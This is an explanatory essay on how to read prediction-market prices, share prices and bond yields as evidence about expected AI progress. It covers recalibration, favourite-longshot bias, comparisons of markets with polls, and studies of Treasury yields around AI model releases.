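Once someone has estimated *a* and *b* from settled contracts, she can use them to correct the price of a new one. This is called recalibration. Le's example is a political contract at 70 cents a week before it closes, with the intercept set to zero for simplicity:

1. The odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and the log-odds are 0.847.
2. Multiplying by the slope of 1.83 gives 1.55.
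3. Log-odds of 1.55 are odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of 83 per cent.

The correction is large, but when it is applied to a market on AI progress, the corrected probability depends heavily on which slope is used. One example is the contract on Google having the best AI model at the end of December, which stood at 12 cents in late July 2026, with five months to go.

| Slope borrowed from trades over a month before closing | Corrected probability |
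|---|---|
| Kalshi politics, 1.73 | 3% |
| Kalshi cryptocurrency, 1.36 | 6% |
| Kalshi finance, 1.20 | 8% |
| Polymarket politics, 1.08 | 10% |
| Kalshi entertainment, 0.96 | 13% |

Le's study doesn't help her choose. None of its six subjects is technology. On Polymarket, technology launches went into a leftover category with celebrity news and internet jokes. That category held 42.5 per cent of the contracts, but Le did not estimate a separate slope for it. Le also tested whether the pattern in five subjects could predict the slopes in the sixth, and the predictions were poor.

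The slopes found in political markets should apply to AI markets only if their cause is present there too. If partisan conviction explains them, there is little reason to expect similar slopes on a leaderboard contract, where traders can all see the current scores and few people have strong feelings about the winner. A contract on the announcement of AGI might be closer to politics, since people do fall into camps over it. But this is a guess, because Le hasn't confirmed that partisan conviction causes the slopes even in election markets.

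Applying the "over a month" column to long AI contracts, such as one on AGI before 2031, would also mean extrapolating well beyond the data. Researchers can only estimate slopes from contracts that have settled, and the earliest trade in Le's data is from July 2021, so the data can't include a Kalshi trade made five years before its contract settled. The column must therefore mostly reflect contracts with months left to run.

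Recalibrating each contract separately also goes wrong when only one of them can win. Suppose contracts on three companies trade at 60, 25 and 15 cents. A slope of 1.73 with no intercept turns these prices into probabilities of 67, 13 and 5 per cent, which add up to 85. The forecaster then has to scale them up to total 100, which puts the favourite at about 79 per cent.

### The favourite-longshot bias

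*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, September 2026) includes a technology category in its analysis of 588 million Polymarket trades, made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had kept it until the contract settled. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and those at 90 cents or more as favourites.

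Favourites earned a little on average, between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent depending on the method. The result for longshots depends on what one averages:

- If every dollar counts equally, longshots lost 19 per cent, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 47 per cent to a gain of 8.
- If every contract counts equally, they lost 6 per cent.
- If every event counts equally, they gained 4 per cent.

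An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. The figure changes sign because longshots did worse in events with many contracts, and those events carry the most weight when each contract counts separately. This matters for AI because a market on the best model lists a dozen or more companies, most of them priced at a few cents. Traders also put more money into the longshots that did worse. The heavily traded contract on Meituan fits that pattern.

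In the technology category, longshots lost 21 per cent when each contract was weighted equally and 19 per cent when each dollar was. The dollar-weighted loss is less certain because its uncertainty interval includes zero. Favourites earned about 0.8 per cent by either method. The category contained 4,308 traded contracts across 1,016 events, with $260 million of purchases. AI contracts are presumably only some of these, alongside contracts on product launches and other company news.

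A 19 per cent loss on money invested in longshots means those contracts paid out 19 per cent less often than their average price implied. So a technology contract priced at 5 cents would pay out about 4 per cent of the time and, given the return on favourites, one priced at 95 cents would pay out just under 96 per cent of the time. Reading 5 cents as 5 per cent is therefore only about one percentage point off, even though a bettor buying at that price would lose about a fifth of her stake on average.

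Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the average error on longshots across all of Polymarket was about a quarter of a percentage point. With every contract counted equally, longshots paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, yet their average return was negative. This can happen because the same small error produces a much bigger percentage loss on a 1-cent contract than on a 9-cent contract. The proportional error matters more to someone reading the price of a rare disaster, since 1 per cent and 2 per cent call for different precautions.

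The bias also appears at prices above 10 cents. With every contract counted equally, purchases lost money at most prices below 50 cents, with the largest losses at around 20 to 25 cents, and made money at most prices above 50 cents. Le's slopes for politics would produce the same pattern. Moshrefi reports that Bürgi, Deng and Whelan also found a favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi, using about 300,000 contracts from every category. The bias is common, but sports contracts on Polymarket are an exception, since longshots among them made money by both of the main methods.

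The Polymarket data give little support to two popular explanations of the longshot bias. If a small group of habitual gamblers caused it, they should have lost a larger share of their money on longshots than other people did. The tenth of accounts with the strongest taste for longshots lost 22 per cent on them in the following month, and everyone else lost 20 per cent. If the bias came from the cash that sellers have to tie up, longshot buyers should have lost less in events where Polymarket lets sellers use the same dollar to back several outcomes. They lost 26 per cent of what they spent in those events and 10 per cent in the others. The two sets of events differ in other ways too, so tied-up cash may still have an effect, especially on contracts that last for years.

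Heavy trading didn't remove the bias either. Buyers of longshots lost 29 per cent on the contracts with the most previous trading, and 4 to 7 per cent on the others. Asterisk found that contracts with more trading were more accurate if they lasted 90 days or longer, but found no clear relationship for shorter ones. These findings can both be true, because Asterisk measured accuracy at every price and the 29 per cent loss is for only the cheapest purchases. Popular contracts may attract both well-informed traders and people who like a cheap bet with a big prize.

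### Markets against polls

Market prices can be roughly calibrated and still be less accurate than the probabilities researchers would get by asking people directly. Comparing Polymarket with Metaculus can't show which method is more accurate, because the two sites have different forecasters and questions. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to methods.

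*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Some traded in a market, and others stated probabilities, alone or in teams. The researchers ranked the traders by earnings and the others by Brier score. In both seasons the market price was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities.

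The polls did better when the researchers gave more weight to forecasters with good track records. With this kind of weighting, polls of teams of up to 15 people were the most accurate method, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that the result surprised them.

That experiment still compared different people with different information. In the tournament's third year, the project assigned 535 volunteers to a market and required each to state a probability before placing an order. The same people, looking at the same prices, produced both a market price and a poll. They forecast the answers to 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal in the South China Sea by a certain date. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

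The researchers combined the stated probabilities in three steps. First, they kept only the most recent fifth of the answers. Second, they gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 for past accuracy and raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. Third, they moved the weighted average away from 50 per cent with the formula *p*²/[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²], which turns 70 per cent into 84. This step, called extremising, is the same as recalibration with a slope of 2 and no intercept. The researchers chose the settings using earlier years of the tournament, not the questions they then scored.

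| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Most recent fifth only | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| Also extremised | 0.105 |

(The scores here are half the published ones, which run from 0 to 2.) The final poll beat the market, but by so little that a gap this large would appear about 15 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good. The average of the final poll and the price was significantly more accurate than the price alone, and did better on 85 per cent of the questions. This suggests the traders had information that their trading hadn't put into the price.

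Extremising improved the poll but not the market prices. Le's slopes for Kalshi politics, around 1.8, would imply almost as strong a correction, and the tournament's questions were also political, with many lasting for months. This is another reason to be wary of applying one market's slope to another, even within the same subject.

The tournament suited polls better than AI questions do, because the poll in the table beats the market only when it gives more weight to people with a record of accuracy, and few people have a long record on AI questions. The median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel isn't weighted by past accuracy, so it more closely resembles the polls that did worse than the market. But the market in the experiment had hundreds of active traders spread over 113 questions, whereas some AI contracts have attracted only a few hundred dollars. The volunteers in the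 experiment also had no real money at stake, since they got a $250 gift card for taking part in enough questions, whatever their results.

### The missing test for AI

No known study measures the accuracy of AI contracts alone or compares Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi on the same AI questions. Asterisk tried to compare the real-money platforms with Manifold and Metaculus across all subjects but found too few questions in common. Another comparison matched 64 questions between Manifold and Metaculus, but many were about the war in Ukraine.

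Accuracy scores are easy to misread when the forecasts are on different questions. Metaculus's track-record page at one time showed an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, against 0.126 on all questions. The AI score is barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time, but the AI questions may have been harder, and nobody knows what traders would have scored on them. Hypermind (2026), a forecasting company, reports that it is essentially level with Polymarket and Kalshi when it measures all three by the same method. However, the questions may still have differed in difficulty, and the company was evaluating its own accuracy.

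Much of the data needed for a proper test is public. The developer wasabipesto runs Brier.fyi, a site on forecasting accuracy, and has built software that collects data from all four platforms. A sound comparison would pair questions that have the same resolution rule and deadline, and record all the forecasts at the same times, such as 90, 30 and 7 days before the deadline. For markets, it should use the midpoint between buy and sell offers and leave out contracts with no real trading, such as those on the placeholder companies at 50 cents. Researchers should choose the pairs before they know the outcomes. If they only used questions that had already settled, they would miss the long contracts on which traders and forecasters are most likely to differ.

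The hardest requirement to meet is the number of questions. In the third-year experiment, the gap between the poll and the market was so small relative to its variation between questions that a study would need about 400 independent questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post about a later analysis of the same tournament, counts 147 questions and 1,300 forecasters over four years. Monthly contracts on the best AI model provide only twelve results a year. A dozen company contracts within the same month add little, because one company's win settles all of them.

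Estimating a slope for AI contracts would take nearly as many. If the true slope were 1.3, contracts at 20 cents would pay out about 14 per cent of the time, and those at 80 cents about 86 per cent. Detecting that slope with the same 80 per cent chance would take more than 300 independent contracts at those prices. Zhang and Zhao ran a similar test on 178 settled Polymarket contracts on all subjects in *Winning by Peeking* (2026). Their results leaned towards the favourite-longshot bias, but the bias was no longer statistically significant once they pooled the contracts instead of searching through each price band.

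Until someone runs such a test, a reader who finds a market price and a Metaculus median for the same AI event can reasonably average the two, provided the two questions really are the same. The evidence for averaging is limited, since it comes from geopolitics, a single group of volunteers, and a poll that the researchers had weighted carefully.

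## What share and bond prices say about expected AI progress

Unlike an event contract, a share has no resolution rule. It entitles its owner to part of whatever a company earns for as long as the company lasts, and investors value it by adding up the profits they expect and discounting the distant ones:

share price = sum over future years *t* of (expected profit in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the yearly return investors demand for holding the share. Better AI can change the price by changing how much money the industry makes, how much of it this company keeps, or *r*. A higher price doesn't show which of these changed, and none of the three measures what AI models can do.

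Suppose someone tries to get a probability out of a share price anyway. If the share would be worth *H* should AI transform the economy and *L* otherwise, a price *P* implies a probability of

*p* = (*P* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

For a share priced at $100 with *L* at $60, the probability is 50 per cent if *H* is $140, 20 per cent if it is $260 and 10 per cent if it is $460. The rules of an event contract fix *H* at a dollar and *L* at zero. The reader has to guess both values for a share, and the probability depends largely on those guesses.

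The discount rate causes another problem. If profits grow at a steady rate *g*, the sum above simplifies to next year's profit divided by *r* − *g*. A company that will earn $10 a share next year, with profits growing at 3 per cent and investors demanding 8 per cent, is worth 10/0.05, or $200 a share. If AI raises expected profit growth to 4 per cent but also raises the return investors demand to 10 per cent, the price drops to 10/0.06, or $167, even though the company is expected to earn more. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that real interest rates affect every asset price in this way, and they prefer to look at the rates themselves.

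### Nvidia on 27 January 2025

On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of the leading AI models, fell by about 17 per cent, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors were reacting to R1, a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had released a week earlier. R1 came close to the best American models and seemed to have cost far less to build, so the news was, if anything, good news about AI.

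Investors had to judge how cheaper AI capability would affect demand for chips. Sales depend on how many tasks people want AI to do and how many chips each task needs. If the chips needed per task fall by half and use rises by 50 per cent, sales drop by a quarter. If use triples instead, sales rise by half. On that Monday investors seem to have feared something like the first outcome, or that Nvidia would lose its power to charge high prices.

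The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. It could reflect a permanent 17 per cent cut in expected profits, a new one-in-three chance that profits will be half of what investors had expected, or a rise in *r* − *g* from 4 to 4.8 per cent with no change in next year's profit. Nvidia's price fell because a laboratory had found a cheaper way to make a good model, so anyone using the price to gauge AI progress would have lowered their forecast in response to an advance.

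A broader set of shares might help a little. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) predicts in an appendix that if investors expected AGI to make the world rich, companies it could replace would lose value, while its owners and suppliers would gain. If they expected it to be deadly, all productive assets would lose value. But investors would still have to decide which companies belong in which group, and the DeepSeek episode suggests how quickly they can change their minds.

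### The interest-rate argument

Government bonds can be used to gauge expected AI progress without guessing which company will win. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it pays out, so the yield falls when investors bid up the price. The real yield is what remains after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real yields can show whether investors expect transformative AI. In a podcast interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin roughly defined the term as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, with the economy growing by something like 30 per cent a year.

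The argument has five premises:

1. Transformative AI would bring either extremely fast growth or human extinction.
2. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and people who expect everyone to be dead have none.
3. When people save less, borrowers must offer a higher real interest rate to attract money.
4. Investors in long-term bonds are well informed and act on what they expect.
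5. Long-term real rates are not especially high.

If all five premises hold, investors don't expect transformative AI within the life of the bonds. In the original version of the argument, posted online in January 2023, Chow and colleagues also allowed that investors might be radically underestimating how soon the technology will arrive. In that case the fourth premise is false, and low rates are no reason to think the technology is far off.

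Much of the argument's appeal is that real interest rates rise whether people expect AI to speed up growth or to cause extinction. In share prices these expectations can offset each other, since a risk of extinction lowers prices and faster growth may raise them. Companies also borrow heavily to build data centres, which should push real rates up further.

In simplified form, the theory behind the second and third premises is

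real rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly chance that money stops mattering − allowance for uncertainty

The number *γ* describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With *γ* at 2, a common assumption, each additional percentage point of expected growth adds two percentage points to the real rate. Uncertainty lowers the rate because worried people save more. If money stopped mattering, the effect on the rate would be the same whether everyone was dead or everyone already had all they wanted.

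When Halperin recorded the interview on 31 March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He considered this within the historical range and thought efforts to fight inflation probably explained the rise since the pandemic. He thought economic growth of 5 per cent a year would be astounding but hard to detect in bond yields. He uses yields to rule out growth of 10 to 30 per cent starting soon.

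### How much probability a 2.75 per cent rate leaves room for

"Markets don't expect transformative AI" could mean that investors give it a 1 per cent or a 40 per cent chance. The same theory can give an upper limit on that probability.

Suppose there is a chance *p* that, before a 30-year bond pays out, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that another dollar is worthless to them. The bond is then worth only a fraction 1 − *p* of what it would otherwise be worth. Spread over 30 years, this adds roughly

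−ln(1 − *p*) / 30

to the yearly yield. Investors who were 90 per cent sure would demand an extra 7.7 points, and real rates are nowhere near that. At 50 per cent the addition is 2.3 points. At 20 per cent it is only 0.7 points, which would be easy to miss when long-term rates have risen by about 3.5 points since the depths of the pandemic, mostly for reasons unconnected with AI.

Running the calculation backwards requires knowing what the rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI.

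| 30-year real rate without AI | Chance of transformative AI within 30 years implied by a 2.75% rate |
|---|---|
| 2.75% | 0% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 1.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 40% |

Nobody can observe the number in the first column. The calculation also treats money as worthless after AI arrives, and if the boom were milder, the same rate would imply a higher probability. The argument is strong against people who are nearly certain that explosive growth is imminent, but much weaker against someone who sees a one-in-four chance of it by the 2050s. It doesn't conflict with the LEAP experts' forecast of a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, because AI could meet their standard for office work without making the economy grow by 30 per cent a year.

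### Objections to the argument

*No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* disputes the fourth premise. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is known.) The post argues that investors can't expect to get rich by betting on an early date for AGI, because the bet ties up their money until the money is no use to them. By then they are either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. It also argues that investors who believe in an early date will spend more, but none of them can spend enough to move the interest rate. A comment on the appendix about share prices adds that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 per cent. An event contract on extinction would likewise pay out only when nobody could use the money.

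One reasonable reply is that an investor who bets against long-term bonds can profit before AI arrives, if other investors come to share her view. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.75 to 3.75 per cent, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its price, and she could still spend the profit. But she has to stay solvent until the others change their minds, possibly through years of losses. The reply is convincing if investors change their minds gradually, but much less so if most do so only at the last moment.

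Others doubt that faster growth would raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth only means more of the same goods, another dollar becomes less useful as people get richer, so they have less reason to save. But if AI creates things that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add healthy years of life, people may want to save to afford them. In some economic models with a growing variety of goods, faster growth occurs alongside flat or falling real yields.

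The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets the gains. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over workers' income and households control a share of the automated labour that depends on their wealth when the technology arrives. Interest rates rise substantially before that date. A year later, Maresca reached the opposite result with a different model. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 per cent.

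The second model works because the people who own risky assets collect most of the gains. Those who set the price of safe bonds may own few shares and depend on wages that AI threatens. Like the translator, they would value a dollar more if AGI arrived, so they save as much as they can. Halperin's "gut check" was that growth above 10 per cent would certainly push up rates a lot. Maresca's later model is a direct counterexample, but only a theoretical one.

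Evidence from real economies is mixed. Chow and colleagues found that, across countries, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a modest or even negative relationship. None of the countries was growing at 30 per cent a year, so applying even the favourable result to growth that fast requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

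### Bond yields around 30 model releases

The level of interest rates reflects inflation policy, government borrowing, demographics and much else, so a change in rates just after AI news should be easier to connect to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; substantially revised in July 2026) uses this approach. It examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

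The study uses ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones, whose payments rise with consumer prices. It uses bonds because their payments are nearly certain, so a change in price mainly reflects how much investors value money in the future. A change in a share price may instead reflect new expectations about profits.

Bond yields fell around the average release, although on the interest-rate argument impressive releases should have raised them. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi think leaks may explain the early start, since outsiders sometimes try a model early. METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

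They then split the releases using the Metaculus question on the first general AI system, whose criteria include assembling a model car. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved earlier.

To judge whether this could be luck, they used the permutation test in the table, which compares the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number per calendar year as the real ones. In the time-shift test, they kept the release dates but moved the yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Each *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

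| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction doesn't cover the choice between two window lengths. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller *p*-value to allow for it, which gives 0.078 for all the releases and 0.014 for the 17 under the permutation test. So the result is borderline for all the releases and fairly strong for the 17. The time-shift test is weaker partly because it has to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

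A clear fall in one group but not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially with only 13 releases in the second. A better test ranks all 30 releases by the change in yields and by the change in the Metaculus date, and checks whether the two rankings agree. They agree over the shorter window, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.003, but not clearly over the longer one (0.441).

Share prices showed no comparable response. Except for short stretches early in the window, Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 index moved around these releases much as they did around random dates. The January 2025 crash was therefore not typical of how Nvidia's shares respond to a new model.

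### How solid the bond result is

Thirty dates is a small sample, and sixteen of them are in 2025. Each window runs 30 trading days either side of a date, about three months in all, so the windows overlap heavily and include a lot of unrelated news. For example, one release came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after dropping any single date. Dropping any two or three dates didn't change the direction of the results, but some of those combinations made them statistically insignificant. The fall around the 17 releases remained significant for longer-term bonds after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

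At least one date seems to be wrong. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) changed the release date of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024 after checking Google's log. This probably doesn't matter much, because the result doesn't depend on any single date.

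The choice of models may matter more. Nearly all the releases were of closed models, which people can use only through the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points for the median closed model and rose by roughly the same amount for the median open one. Across all the releases combined, the effect was about zero.

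Expected AI progress doesn't easily explain why yields moved differently around open and closed model releases. The two kinds of model use similar technology, and Björkegren found that forecasts of AGI shifted similarly around both. He also found no meaningful difference in yield movements according to how good a model was, or whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later. The finding about dates conflicts with the split in the July 2026 paper, possibly because the samples differ. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around releases with an earlier AGI date, but with less statistical significance. The contrast between open and closed models is a firmer result than the rise around open releases, which was hard to separate from the general trend in some of Björkegren's tests.

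### Why good AI news might lower yields

In the standard theory, a lower real yield means that investors expect less growth, more uncertainty or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, meaning catastrophe or unlimited abundance, in which money stops mattering. Andrews and Farboodi used a simple version of this theory to estimate how beliefs changed when yields fell, and found that uncertainty explained little of the fall. With *γ* at 2, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. If growth expectations didn't change, it instead lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

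Added up over 30 releases, these numbers mean that expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. The alternative is a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. That chance must then have been at least 2.93 per cent before ChatGPT came out, or about 59 per cent over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors in 2022 thought catastrophe or limitless abundance was more likely than not in that time. Andrews and Farboodi also find the sizes surprising, and describe some of the model's assumptions as implausible.

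Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting more growth. In Maresca's later model, AI enriches shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds worry about their wages. The economist Ricardo Caballero proposes that wealthy households receive most of the gains from AI and save much of them, which increases demand for safe assets.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the government's budget. Faster growth brings in more tax, but spending barely responds. Using the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, they calculate that when slower productivity growth costs the government a dollar of revenue, its spending falls by only about eight cents. Faster growth therefore leaves more money to repay the debt. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would make the existing debt worth $1.3 trillion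 more and, if investors fully priced this in, lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. (Elsewhere in the same post they give 1.01 points for the same scenario, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

The 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days around the 17 AI releases in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. Using the lower estimate from Kung and colleagues, this fall implies a rise of about 0.013 points in expected yearly growth. Under the standard model, a similar fall in yields implies a drop of 0.049 points.

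There is some evidence against their explanation. If investors had come to see American government debt as safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern. This test isn't decisive, because Kung and colleagues expect most of the effect to come through lower inflation and a smaller reward for holding long-term bonds. They also warn that Congress might use any windfall for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

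### The long-run rate

Christensen and Rudebusch asked a slightly different question, about the neutral rate, which is the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. Most estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, and one popular explanation is that investors expect AI to raise productivity. Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about the direction of AI's effect. Michael Barr, a governor, argues that AI should raise the neutral rate, while the views of Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, imply a lower one.

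Four daily estimates of the neutral interest rate, all based on bond prices, rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows to September 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch added up each estimate's changes in three-day windows around 26 AI releases. If AI news had driven the rise, these totals should have been positive, but all four were negative, between −0.23 and −0.35 percentage points. AI news accounted for none of the rise, while news about government budgets accounted for about a fifth.

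Yields also fell in the short windows, which supports Andrews and Farboodi's finding because shorter windows include less unrelated news. But the evidence is modest. Only one of the four neutral-rate estimates fell significantly at the 5 per cent level, and two more did at the 10 per cent level. The estimates also fell by an average of 0.23 points in the windows around Fed meetings, so AI releases aren't the only events around which rates fell against a general upward trend.

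AI could still be part of the reason the neutral rate rose. Investors learn about AI from earnings reports, rumours and companies borrowing billions for data centres, mostly on days without a major release. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, whose 2026 study Andrews and Farboodi cite, infer high expected growth from how much American technology companies are spending on AI, though with great uncertainty.

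### Reading the sign and the size

| Explanation for the fall in yields | What investors would have to believe after good AI news |
|---|---|
| Standard theory | Growth will be slower, or an extreme outcome is less likely |
| Unequal gains (Maresca) | Growth will be faster, but bond buyers will get little of it |
| Saving by the rich (Caballero) | Wealthy households will have more to save |
| Safer government debt (Kung and colleagues) | Growth will be faster and tax revenue higher |

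The direction in which yields move therefore can't show whether investors raised or lowered their expectations of AI. Yields could fall because investors expect less from AI, because they worry less about extinction, or because they expect more growth but worry about who will benefit. Choosing between these explanations requires other evidence, such as changes in wages, saving or the price of insurance against default. Christensen and Rudebusch looked at saving rates and surveys of inflation expectations and found nothing that favoured any particular explanation.

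The size of the implied fall in growth has the same weakness. Even within the standard theory, it is 0.098 points per release if *γ* is 1 and about 0.025 if *γ* is 4. Growth is also only an indirect measure of capability. An AI model could do most office work while regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of electricity kept the economy growing at its usual pace, and bond prices would hardly change even if investors foresaw all of this correctly.

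If the result holds up in a larger sample, it would show that investors in one of the world's biggest markets take the economic effects of AI seriously enough to trade on them, which is roughly what Andrews and Farboodi claim. Their Metaculus split doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because even the 13 releases that pushed the AGI date back weren't really bad news about AI progress. On a separate Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17.

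If long-term real yields rose by five or more percentage points while inflation, government borrowing and Fed policy stayed the same, the rise would be hard to explain without a widespread belief in explosive growth or catastrophe, though yields alone couldn't show which. But a change of a tenth of a percentage point after a model release is no reason to revise a forecast of a benchmark score or of METR's time horizon.

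## Telling new information from a price move driven by a story

A contract on an AI event might jump from 20 to 50 cents on the day of a model launch. The launch may have made the event that much more likely, or traders may have overreacted to a good story. A price move is narrative-driven if it is larger than the change in probability that the available evidence supports, or unrelated to that change.

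Suppose that if the event is going to happen, the launch was 1.5 times as likely as it would be otherwise. The old price of 20 cents implies odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or a probability of 27 per cent. The launch therefore justifies 7 cents of the 30-cent rise, and the other 23 are narrative-driven unless traders know something that the public doesn't. With real news, nobody can look up this ratio, so a reader has to use the price's behaviour and what else moves with it to judge how much of the change is justified.

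### How economic stories spread

The economist Robert Shiller argues in *Narrative Economics* (2019) that stories about the economy spread like diseases. People who find a story gripping pass it on until they lose interest. He uses a standard model of epidemics, in which a story's spread depends on how fast tellers win over new listeners and how fast they drop the story. Suppose each teller would win over one person a week if nobody had heard the story yet, and 40 per cent of tellers drop it each week. The number of tellers grows until 60 per cent of people have heard the story. After that, each teller wins over fewer than 0.4 new people a week, so the number of tellers shrinks.

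This calculation is the same whether or not the story is true. A famous person or a vivid scene helps a story spread, as with the tale of the economist Arthur Laffer sketching his tax curve on a napkin. If traders buy while a story is spreading and sell when it fades, the price rises and falls even though nobody has learned anything about the event.

Old facts can also move a price when people start repeating them, so the story doesn't have to be false. DeepSeek's R1 had been public for a week when Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025. In *GPT-5*, a post from August 2025, Zvi says he thinks the stock market was "suddenly realizing various known facts" and misunderstanding others. He blames, among other things, talk of Chinese momentum and a misleading claim that the model had cost six million dollars. His account resembles Shiller's, but investors also had a real question about the demand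 for chips, and a week is a short time to answer it.

### Other reasons a price can jump

Private information moves a price before the public hears the news. An employee who buys contracts because she knows a release date looks just like an excited fan to outsiders. Her purchases will turn out to be well founded, but when the price moves, outsiders can't tell why.

Traders can also change their minds about what the resolution rule means. If they notice that a "best model" contract ignores the leaderboard's default ranking, they are right to trade on it, and the price may jump even though they have learned nothing new about any model.

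When few people have orders open, a single new or cancelled order can shift the midpoint by several cents. Orrery's *The market moved* shows that a contract on Google having the third-best AI model at the end of July 2026 rose 4 percentage points in a day to 9 cents. The contract had no recorded trading, yet the page suggests that traders "may be reading new information" from the leaderboard.

Something similar happened with a contract on which individual model would be best at the end of August. In an early copy of Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31*, the commentary attributed a near-even split in prices to "tight competition" between models. Nobody had traded yet, so no trader had set those prices, and they added up to 149 per cent. After $23,063 of trading, the contract's prices added up to about 102 per cent.

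### How far a well-founded probability can travel

If a forecaster uses all the evidence she has, she can't predict which way her probability will move. If she is at 40 per cent and expects to be at 50 next week, she should already say 50. Her probability today is therefore the average of the values it might take tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

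Price rises and falls don't have to be equally common. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 stood at 12 cents in early June 2026, with about 210 days to go. If an announcement was equally likely on any day, each day had about a 1 in 1,750 chance of bringing one, which would raise the price by 88 cents. On every other day, the price should have fallen by about a twentieth of a cent. That decline would look like a trend, but nobody could expect to profit from trading on it.

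A price can drift without any news, even when the event's probability stays the same. In the earlier example of an impossible event four years away, "Yes" cost 14.5 cents because traders didn't want to lock up their money. That price would fall to zero as the deadline approached.

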